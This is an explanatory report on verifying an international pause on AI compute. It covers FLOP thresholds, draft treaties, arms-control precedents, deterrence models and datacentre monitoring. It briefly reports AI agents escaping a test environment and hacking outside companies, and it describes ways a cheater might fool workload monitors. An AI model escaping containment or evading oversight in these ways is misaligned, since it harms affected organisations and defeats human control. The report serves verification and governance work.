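# Verifying an International Pause on AI Compute

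## What a compute pause would stop, and why it is checked through chips

A compute pause is an agreement between states to stop some or all large-scale AI work by restricting the use of the computer chips it runs on. No such agreement exists. The idea has entered ordinary politics because the companies that build the most capable systems now say they may need to slow down, and neither they nor their governments want to do so alone. Each party to a pause would therefore need to check for itself that the others had stopped, and the evidence it needed would depend on exactly what they had agreed to stop.

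### Chips, training and inference

A current AI model is a list of numbers, called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. Training is the calculation that sets the weights. A computer runs examples through the model, measures how far off the output is, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers, which leaves the weights unchanged. Training a leading model is a single job that occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, whereas inference consists of many small jobs. The same chips do both, which is much of why a partial pause is hard to check.

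AI chips are processors that do vast numbers of multiplications at once. Datacentres house them by the thousand and supply electricity, cooling and the fast cabling that lets many chips work on one problem. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic operation, and the usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP. Hardware is usually compared with the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. It performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the numerical precision common in training. A chip with twice that performance counts as two H100-equivalents.

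So FLOP measure work, and H100-equivalents measure the capacity to do it. A simple product links them:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of the rated speed. At that speed, 1,000 H100s would need about 29 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold in the best-developed draft treaty.

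### Why agreements count chips

Progress in AI comes from more computation and better algorithms, but only computation leaves much physical trace. An algorithm can be written in a paper or remembered by an engineer, and inspectors cannot count how many people know it. The weights of a finished model fit on a few disks, and a copy works as well as the original.

Chips are far easier to count. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base their verification scheme on this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. They argue that limits on training are practical to verify because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them. By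 their figures, 16 H100s cost about 500,000 US dollars in 2025, or a little over 30,000 each. At that price, the thousand chips in the example above would have cost some 30 million dollars, excluding the building and power supply.

Few firms can make such chips. Nvidia designs the largest share of them but has no factory to produce them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures Nvidia's chips and most of the other leading designs, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. In China, Huawei designs chips and SMIC manufactures them, so a full count of the world's chips would need Chinese production records as well as Taiwanese ones.

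Frontier AI development is concentrated too, mostly in the United States and China, according to Scher and colleagues. They estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest actor would need perhaps a couple of years. Nearly every design therefore starts with these two governments and adds the rest later.

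Governments fear capable AI systems, and a limit on chips is only a proxy for a limit on those systems. The computation needed to build one also keeps falling. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability drop by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a system that takes about 80 times as much computation today. A single invention can speed up this decline. According to the same line of research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a sevenfold saving, equal to around two years of progress. Counting chips works for as long as dangerous systems need a lot of them, and nobody knows how long that will be.

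### Four agreements under one name

People use the word "pause" for at least four different things, and a verifier would have to look for something different in each case.

The mildest common version bans **training above a threshold**. The parties pick a number of FLOP, and nobody may train a model with more. Smaller training runs and inference continue, so ordinary users would notice little. This version is the hardest to verify, because a datacentre full of busy chips is legal, and permitted and forbidden uses differ only in what the chips are computing.

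A ban on **all training** removes the argument over where the line should go. Existing models would keep answering questions, but no new ones would appear. The verifier would still have to tell training from inference on chips that can do either. Scher and colleagues point out that an agreement must also control inference if a model is dangerous just to run or can automate a good part of AI research. In 2025 they could treat that as a future problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts that by June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was disclosing that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. A ban that covers only training would leave models of that kind available for large amounts of AI research.

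Under a **freeze on chips**, the parties stop adding to the world's stock of AI hardware but may use their existing chips however they like. Inspectors check chip factories instead of datacentres. There are few factories to check, and nobody needs to look at anyone's calculations. But the freeze doesn't stop anything that is already possible. A company with 100,000 chips could keep training on them, with longer runs and better algorithms every year. The freeze caps computing speed, and probably works best alongside one of the other versions.

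Finally, the parties could switch **everything off**. This would stop inference as well as training, so hospitals, software firms and about a billion ordinary users would lose their AI services. The verifier would only have to check whether each chip has power, not what it is computing. But the chips would survive, and a party that changed its mind could turn them back on. Scher and colleagues consider scrapping both the chips and the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decide against it to keep the benefits of existing AI, and accept that a party could break out much sooner as a result.

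Across the four agreements, the more an agreement shuts down, the less its verifier has to know about what the remaining chips are doing. The freeze fits this pattern badly because it shuts down little and also requires the verifier to know little.

### The MIRI draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose a version of the threshold ban, with a good deal built around it. A coalition under American and Chinese leadership would sort training runs by size:

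| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

A second rule, on hardware, bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of rated speed would pass 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, so a small unregistered cluster could do some training that requires approval. It would need roughly five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The hardware rule is therefore effective at enforcing the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold but does little to enforce the 10²² one, at least while nobody combines many small clusters.

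The upper threshold is low by current standards. The authors note that it would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. They argue that a low threshold is justified because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous system, and setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. The parties could change the thresholds later.

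A fixed limit on chips would soon fail because reaching a given AI capability will take less and less computation. To keep the same cap on capability, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after the next, and within three years a single H100 would exceed it. Governments would then be policing home computers, which the authors call undesirable whether or not it would work. They therefore propose restricting research as well. The draft would ban work that advances AI toward superintelligence or endangers verification, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They think the ban is enforceable because few people, likely thousands or tens of thousands, have the skills, and states can interview them and protect whistleblowers. This is the most contentious part of the draft, and the authors acknowledge that banning research is normally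 a bad idea. But given how quickly the number of chips would have to shrink, a compute limit meant to last for decades does seem to require some such measure.

The restrictions would stay until, among other conditions, researchers had a record of several years of solving the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The draft also contains export controls aimed mainly at countries outside the coalition, and escalating penalties that begin with diplomacy and sanctions. The costs it lists include useful AI that nobody would build, the loss of the American lead, and the risk that inspections leak secrets. The draft describes the plan as technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warns that advances in AI could weaken it. AI has progressed rapidly in the year since.

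### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the forecast *AI 2027*, published a different design in *AI 2040* on July 9, 2026 (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). The group recommends this design but says it is not predicting that this will happen. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, which delays it until 2040.

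Monitored compute keeps growing in the meantime, and companies in several countries scale up slowly and together. The central measure in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is to make all AI research public, so that governments can understand what is going on and enforce limits, and so that dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. *AI 2040* treats a tiny group controlling the only superintelligent systems as almost as serious a concern as losing control of the systems altogether, and having many companies level at the frontier is partly meant to prevent such concentration. In case the deal falls apart, it gives each side the ability to destroy the other's compute.

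The two designs treat research in opposite ways, and it is unclear whether either group could accept the other's rule. By MIRI's reasoning, published algorithms reduce the number of chips a secret project needs, so Plan A would make hidden chips more valuable every year. The AI Futures Project would presumably reply that secret research is harder to police than open research, and that a growing legal sector keeps any hidden one relatively small. Scher and colleagues reject that kind of comparison in a different context, arguing that states must track down old chips as well as new ones because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

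The designs also differ in what inspectors need to verify. Under the MIRI draft, they mostly need to establish that no large training runs are taking place. Large runs take place all the time under Plan A, so inspectors need to know what is in them.

### Where the politics stands

Until mid-2026, it was mostly think tanks that discussed a compute pause and how to verify it. On June 4, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

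A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints it in full and counts 1,224 signatures. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the statement, and both companies endorsed it. Fortune (2026) noted that it does not ask any company to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told the magazine that many signatories do not want a pause. They want one to be possible, and the statement says the world lacks the means today.

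In September the companies' statements went further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company was considering slowing down, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". These were statements of intent, and a rival government had no way to check them.

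Beijing read the essay as an attack, and it had some grounds, because Amodei had also urged the US government to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines out of Chinese hands and to act against smugglers (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the warning fearmongering (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026), and an editorial in the state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). Any agreement based on chips has this problem. Records of who bought which chips, and where the chips are now, would serve a mutual pause and a policy of holding China back equally well, so a Chinese negotiator would want to know which of the two was being offered.

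The US Treasury has also objected to a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Britain has chosen a broader and softer aim. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to support the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He plans to make human control of AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover people's ability to step in, incident reporting and safety checks by independent bodies (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). None of these measures would limit compute, though the independent checks might get governments used to outside inspection.

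Amodei returned to the question in a post on X on December 6, writing that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that includes China. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the chances of China joining were "very low", "but we should try". The News International reported that Beijing had responded by December 8. Amodei's position is close to the Treasury's, but the Treasury's objection is a prediction about what China would do, while Amodei's condition, as Betz (2026) reported it in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, is that the freeze be verifiable. Whether a freeze can be verified is partly an engineering question.

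## What it means to verify an agreement without trust

The parties also have to decide how much evidence would be enough. Governments have argued over that since the first nuclear test-ban talks. Most of the vocabulary for AI verification comes from arms control. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) defines verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. The verifier is the party that checks whether another party, the prover, is complying. In a pause between the United States and China, each country would be both prover and verifier.

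Monitoring means collecting observations, such as satellite pictures of a datacentre's cooling equipment or readings from its electricity meter. Verification also involves judging whether those observations fit the rules. Enforcement is what the parties do about a breach, and even excellent verification is little help if nobody acts on it. Trust means relying on something without being able to check it.

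An agreement also has to give the verifier something to observe. Harack and colleagues set aside agreements about beliefs or intentions, because no evidence could settle whether a state had kept them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims". A promise not to race, for example, would have to be turned into claims that an inspector could check, such as "No chip in this building drew power in March".

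### Correct declarations and complete ones

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the UN-linked body that checks whether civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. The IAEA defines its safeguards as verifying both the correctness and the completeness of states' declarations. A declaration is correct if the declared material is where the state says it is and serves the stated purpose, and complete if the state has no undeclared material. Under a compute pause, correctness means that the declared chips comply with the rules, and completeness means that the party doesn't have enough covert compute to matter.

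Inspectors can check what a country declares and still miss a weapons programme, as they did in Iraq. Iraq had belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, and inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), they saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site. Newspapers had speculated for years about the rest, but nobody had hard information. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors gained much wider access. The record of the IAEA's General Conference that year describes a large military nuclear programme that clearly breached Iraq's obligations and that Iraq was still trying to hide. The earlier inspectors had checked what Iraq declared, but this programme was elsewhere. Between 1991 and 1993, the agency's governing bodies reaffirmed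 that it had the right and the duty to look for undeclared material too.

Completeness is much harder to establish. A state can prove that it has a datacentre by letting inspectors in, but it cannot prove in the same way that it has no others. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. For example, in its findings on Iran for 2006, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the IAEA found that Iran's declared material had stayed in peaceful use, but it had made no progress in determining whether Iran had declared everything.

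Iraq later became an example of the opposite error. By December 1998, according to a summary from the Acronym Institute, the IAEA saw no sign that Iraq could still produce weapons material in significant amounts, though it remained somewhat unsure that its knowledge was complete. Iraq had in fact suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that in 2002, the year before the United States invaded, American intelligence still concluded, almost entirely by presumption, that the programmes were continuing. Iraq had been good at hiding things, so the lack of evidence was not surprising.

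One advantage of verifying compute, compared with many other things a state might hide, is that only so many AI chips exist. Harack and colleagues point out that the more of a finite input the parties can account for, the smaller any hidden activity must be. The search for covert compute can therefore start from the total number of chips, though a secret chip factory or poor production records would make that total unreliable.

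The choice of agreement also affects the two tests differently. Switching off every declared datacentre makes it much easier to check correctness but no easier to check completeness.

### How much certainty is enough

US Secretary of State George Shultz testified in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" (quoted in Harack et al.). He was defending the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which Washington and Moscow scrapped a whole class of missiles. The usual standard is adequate verification, which means the verifier should be able to detect a violation that matters early enough to respond.

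*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), an essay written with James McKeon, describes the IAEA's core aim as timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. For plutonium, the agency sets the significant quantity at eight kilograms, roughly what a first bomb might need, and it aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month.

Such numbers depend on political judgment as well as physics. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) recounts the dispute in *Proving the Negative*, an article on AI verification in the magazine *War on the Rocks*. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so each government had to decide how much doubt it could accept. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they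 signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

States can tolerate more doubt about compliance when a hidden violation could do less harm. They waited decades for a way to verify a ban on chemical weapons before agreeing to one. But they accepted a ban on biological weapons with no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. By the same logic, Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of one hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads change less when everyone already has some.

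Opponents of an agreement can exploit this. A state can muffle a nuclear test by setting it off inside a large enough underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed the geology most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining chance of evasion as disqualifying. Daley expects the same fight over a compute threshold, where anyone who can imagine a way round the rules can declare the whole agreement unverifiable. Panda, drawing on nuclear experience, advises against planning around the worst case, but that advice is harder to follow when the worst case is an uncontrolled superintelligence.

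### One training run

Nobody has yet agreed on an AI equivalent of eight kilograms of plutonium. The obvious candidate is one completed training run above the limit. Inspectors who find diverted plutonium can seal and remove it. If they find a cluster after the run has ended, they can seize the chips, but copies of the weights could be anywhere. A verifier has "information, not a warning", in Daley's words, if it learns of the run this late.

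How early a verifier needs to detect a hidden cluster depends on the cluster's size. A cluster of 100 H100s would need most of a year to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while 1,000 would need about a month and 10,000 about three days. Inspectors who visited the right building every quarter would have several chances to catch the 100-chip cluster but could miss the two larger ones entirely. Uppsala University (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from arms control history, recommending continuous monitoring as the main layer, with on-site inspection of anomalies. This works only at declared sites, because a verifier can't put sensors in a building it doesn't know about.

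A single run might not be decisive. If the threshold is as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, a run just above it might only reproduce a capability that others already have. Developers also usually run many experiments before a large run, and a finished model still needs chips to do much work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, an engineering draft from August 2026, leaves open whether defeating a slowdown would take several covert runs, and at what scale.

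Whether one training run is a significant violation probably depends on what the model can do. If it could automate a large part of AI research, one run might be enough, because the cheater could use the model to improve the next one. A verifier can't know this in advance, which is a good reason to treat any completed run above the threshold as significant. Even that definition would become outdated because, as Daley notes, reasoning models can gain new capabilities from more computation at inference, with no new training run to detect.

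### When cheating does not pay

Verification doesn't have to make cheating impossible. The August draft borrows a concept from cryptography, the covert adversary, meaning a party that will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. Such a party holds back when

p × C > G

where p is the chance of detection, C is what detection would cost the cheater and G is what it expects to gain.

Suppose a country would gain 100 units by cheating and face a penalty of 150 if caught. The chance of detection must then exceed two thirds to deter it. If a covert project takes six months and the verifier has a 10% chance of noticing it each month, the chance of detection over the whole project is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. The expected penalty is 70 units, which is less than the gain, so the country still benefits from cheating. If the monthly chance is 20%, the chance over the whole project rises to 74% and the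 expected penalty to 111 units, which is more than the gain.

That calculation assumes the cheater keeps its gain even after detection, as it would if the weights already existed. If the verifier can stop the project in time, the cheater also loses the gain, and the condition becomes p × C > (1 − p) × G. With the same numbers, the chance of detection has to exceed 40%, so the original 10% monthly chance is enough. In this example, detecting the project in time to stop it deters cheating as much as doubling the monthly chance of detection.

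Timing matters even more when the gain from cheating is very large. A government that expects AI to bring lasting dominance might value that gain above any penalty its rivals could impose. If G is larger than C, no chance of detection can satisfy the first inequality, because p cannot exceed one. Detection in time could still deter such a government, but if the gain were ten times the penalty, the chance of that would have to be above 90%. A government that fears losing control of its own AI, however, may consider the gain quite small. Nobody can measure these quantities, so the inequality is more useful for showing how each one affects deterrence than for setting an inspection budget.

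The example also overstates the verifier's chance of catching a cheater, because it treats each month's chance of detection as independent. The August draft warns that an attacker can rehearse in secret on a replica of the monitoring equipment, so a trick that works in January will probably still work in June.

Coe and Vaynman build a fuller version, in which one state may secretly arm and another offers it something in return for not doing so. If we ignore the discount they apply to future payoffs, a deal can hold when

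[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × B − k

Here λ is the chance that a period of secret effort succeeds, and τ is the chance that the verifier detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus the deal creates, k is the cost of the effort and B is the benefit of success. A prover who cheats loses its reward if it is caught, and also if it succeeds, because in the model it then reveals its new power in order to bargain with it. The faster a secret project can succeed, the closer the monitoring must be. But the penalty in this version is losing the value of the deal, so a prover who gains a lot from an agreement needs less monitoring. China would value a pause less if it came with permanent limits on its access to chips, and so could need closer monitoring.

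### Faults and breaches

Both versions assume that an alarm always means cheating. Coe and Vaynman concede in a footnote that false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply.

Automated checks on computers would produce many false alarms. One proposed method compares short digital fingerprints of recorded data. A mismatch could mean that someone tampered with the record, but it could also mean that a cosmic ray flipped a bit or that the checking software mishandled an unusual case. If a verifier makes a million checks a day and one in ten million fails by accident, it would find an unexplained mismatch every ten days on average. Real cheating would presumably be much rarer, so most alarms would be false.

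A verifier would soon destroy the agreement if it treated every mismatch as a breach, but if it ignored mismatches, a cheater could pass off a real violation as a malfunction. The August draft proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what its ordinary faults look like, and agreeing on a series of increasingly revealing disclosures that ends with a finding of either error or malice. The testing is ordinary engineering, but the disclosure process is harder because the prover must reveal more at each step and may refuse even if innocent.

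Even long-established nuclear inspection procedures leave room for argument. *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* criticises the language the IAEA uses to report its findings, and judges that safeguards breaches involving South Korea and Egypt were effectively non-compliance, although the IAEA board's responses blurred this. The instruments had already produced their findings, but there was no settled rule for turning those findings into a verdict.

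### What inspection gives away

An innocent prover may have good reasons to refuse inspections. In the 1990s Iraq repeatedly obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office, which handled both the concealment of Iraq's weapons programmes and Saddam's personal security. American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, but Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq was protecting the regime. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

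"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that arms control is rare because monitoring has to meet two conflicting requirements. It must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the verifier would do better to use what it learned, by attacking or out-arming the prover, than to keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of openness meets both requirements. If inspection revealed nothing except whether the prover was complying, only the first requirement would matter, and in the paper's model a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the verifier would see the cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal.

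The history fits reasonably well. Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide from spies, so nobody needed inspectors. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed them, and Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have seen what its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the INF talks the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own soil. The final design used a sensor at a missile factory to detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. *If you can't trust, then verify* recounts that American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russians did the equivalent in Utah.

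Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, and knowing that the talks failed makes it easier to call a trade-off severe. Vaynman has since argued in a book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, also affects when rivals reach agreements and how much inspection they accept.

A datacentre is easy to see from outside, but the work inside it can be as sensitive as weapons research. The same cluster may serve researchers, paying customers and an intelligence agency. To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what data passes between them. Daley points out that the answers would also reveal how fast a state can mobilise its compute and where its bottlenecks lie. He fears a loop in which the prover restricts access to protect its secrets, which leaves the verifier in doubt and leads its politicians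 to demand more access. Better AI analysis doesn't break the loop, because software that can spot a forbidden run can also extract more secrets from the same data, including data the verifier stored years earlier.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the prover check what information leaves the building. Lawfare describes cryptographic techniques for this, in which one party runs an agreed program on its private data and the other can confirm the result without seeing the data. Daley regards it as conjecture that such a filter would work against a hostile state.

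He also suggests asking of any scheme what the verifier must observe, who must reveal it, what else is revealed in the process, and whether detection would come soon enough to be useful. The answers differ a good deal across the tasks a compute verifier might have.

| | Declared site, switched off | Declared site, large training runs banned | Covert compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to observe | Whether the chips have power | What the chips are computing | Signs of undeclared chips |
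| Who reveals it | Site operator, power company | Operator, AI developer, cloud customers | Chipmakers, buyers, perhaps the armed forces |
| What else comes out | Location and size of the site | Model designs, customers, secret government work | Contents of military and intelligence sites |
| In time? | Yes, under constant watch | Only if checks happen during the run | Uncertain |

The trade-off looks worst in the last column. Engineers can try to build a filter for a known machine in a known building, but a search for unknown machines may lead inspectors to a military base. According to Coe and Vaynman, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They think this was defensible, since Iran might have rejected anything more and imperfect monitoring may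 be enough.

### What is left of trust

Some advocates describe the aim as "trustless" verification. Friedman objects to the word in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, because the parties must still trust the baseline declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules for classifying what they find, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. They must also trust each other not to use inspections for spying. He was criticising Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, but the same points would apply to any pause.

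Verification can largely remove the need to trust the other government's word, but not the need for other kinds of trust. Coe and Vaynman argue that if monitoring is good enough, it doesn't matter whether a rival is honest or what it would like to do with a lead.

Engineers may also be able to reduce the need to trust hardware. The design in the August draft doesn't require a chip that both sides trust. Instead, several simple devices from different supply chains compute the same fingerprints of a datacentre's network traffic, and the parties compare the results. Each side relies on the devices it made itself, so a cheat would have to corrupt the other side's device and make it produce believable output. This is still only a design, and it depends on guards and inspectors to ensure that nobody rewires the equipment.

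Guards and inspectors are people, so the need to trust them can be spread among several people but not eliminated. The draft suggests teams with diverse backgrounds who keep watch on each other. If an international body does the job instead, each side has to trust that the body is impartial and free of the other side's spies. Iraq had good reason to doubt that its inspectors were free of spies. Rules of evidence also leave some need for trust. Joint testing before an agreement can settle many arguments early, and Daley points to the scientists who spent two decades developing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. But somebody still has to rule on ambiguous cases. States can avoid trusting a judge if each reaches its own finding, as Panda describes parties doing in arms control, but then they may have two conflicting verdicts and no way to reconcile them.

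The baseline declaration is the weakest point in verification. A verifier can compare it with sales records, satellite images and its own intelligence, and a false declaration would have to be consistent with all of them to go undetected. But these sources cannot prove that a declaration is complete, so the verifier has to rely on an estimate. Filtering the information that inspectors take out of a building also does not limit what an intelligence service can work out from other sources.

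So Friedman is right about the word, but his list is a weaker argument against the idea, because much of it also applied to the INF Treaty, which still eliminated the missiles it covered. His more serious objection is that monitoring can show whether a state has broken an obligation but gives the state no reason to stay in the agreement as technology and relative power change. The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew over a missile that Russia insisted was legal.

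## Powering datacentres down

If the United States and China agreed on a pause tomorrow, inspectors could establish whether each declared datacentre was off, but not reliably what a running one was computing. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) therefore concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting datacentres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the datacentres turn back on. David is a self-described non-expert who used AI heavily for the research, but the conclusion rests on five premises that anyone can examine separately.

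### The argument

Chips without power cannot be used for training, inference or any future method. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP has to fall as algorithms improve, but a requirement to keep chips switched off can stay the same. Powering down does not stop all progress, because the weights remain on disk and researchers can still develop ideas.

Large-scale power use is also hard to hide at a known site. A datacentre with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 140 megawatts when busy, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, and the cooling equipment needed to remove it fills a roof or a field.

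Checking whether a datacentre has power requires no trust in the prover's chips or software, and it doesn't rely on a secret key that someone could steal. By contrast, some researchers want to build chips that prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world, with the delay showing how far away each chip is. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and that anyone who extracts the key can fake the location.

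The check also doesn't expose models or user data, because someone standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. That would be a serious obstacle to checking what a chip is doing, but here inspectors only need to know whether it's on. The visit would still reveal how many chips the site has, what type they are, and how the cables connect them.

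The last premise is that the tools for telling permitted from forbidden work aren't ready. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research and development. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated the readiness of some three dozen measures. They rated periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of datacentres "high", meaning that no technological hurdle remains. They rated monitoring through software, or through mechanisms inside the chips, "low", meaning that not even working prototypes exist. These are preliminary estimates, and one is too coarse to help much here because a single "high" covers chip kill-switches, limits on data links and the classification of workloads from outside.

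Few people are building the missing tools. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton estimated in August 2026 that the world had fewer than a dozen projects and about 15 full-time engineers working on them. He also estimated that all technical research on verification for international coordination had cost less than £15 million, less than the price of a thousand H100s. Milton runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that develops such tools, and has an open interest in more funding, but the field would be tiny even if the true figures were several times higher.

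Two results from November 2026 slightly weaken this premise. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU, the most common type of AI chip, using a Rogowski coil, a loop around a cable that picks up changes in the current. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the current during idling and inference only, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. When hidden training alternated with declared inference, the model caught all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds.

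It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 100,000 chips each had a monitor with that error rate, inspectors would face about 270,000 false alarms a day. This problem may be solvable, because a real training run lasts for days and inspectors could ignore short alarms. The reference recording is a harder problem. An operator who secretly trains a model while the verifier records supposedly permitted work can corrupt the recording, and Kimpson found that the monitor may then miss later training. A power-down needs no reference recording, because a disconnected chip should draw no current.

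The other result is cryptographic. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes work on zkSNARKs, which are short mathematical proofs that can show a statement is true while keeping the underlying data private. A provider could use them to prove that a particular answer came from a particular model, and Anthropic suggests they might contribute to a toolkit for verifying limits on AI. But a proof about a chip's answers doesn't show what the chip was doing during the hours when it delivered none.

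The argument mostly holds for now. Its weakest premise is that the tools don't exist yet, which will stop being true once somebody builds them. The argument also applies only to agreements that restrict what existing chips do, since governments could freeze chip production without switching off any datacentres. Scher and Thiergart think that one partial measure, limiting the data that can pass between groups of chips, needs only minor changes to existing technology, so some datacentres might be switched back on long before the more ambitious tools are finished.

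### A power-down, step by step

The site with 100,000 H100s would have 12,500 servers of eight chips each. Inspectors would begin with an inventory while colleagues watched the exits. If a team needs three minutes to open a server and record its serial numbers, ten teams would finish in about eight working days.

A serial number doesn't prove that a chip works. A party could leave dummies in the racks and use the real chips elsewhere, so inspectors would want to run a short, agreed calculation on a random sample before the power goes off. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips were dummies, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The inventory rules out a false count of the chips in the building and gives inspectors a baseline for detecting later removals.

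Engineers then disconnect the grid supply by removing a length of the conductor that feeds the halls, because someone could close an open circuit breaker again in seconds. They have to do the same for the site's own generators. Large datacentres have enough diesel generators to keep running through a grid failure, and some have gas turbines that run all the time. The electricity company's meter wouldn't register the power from either.

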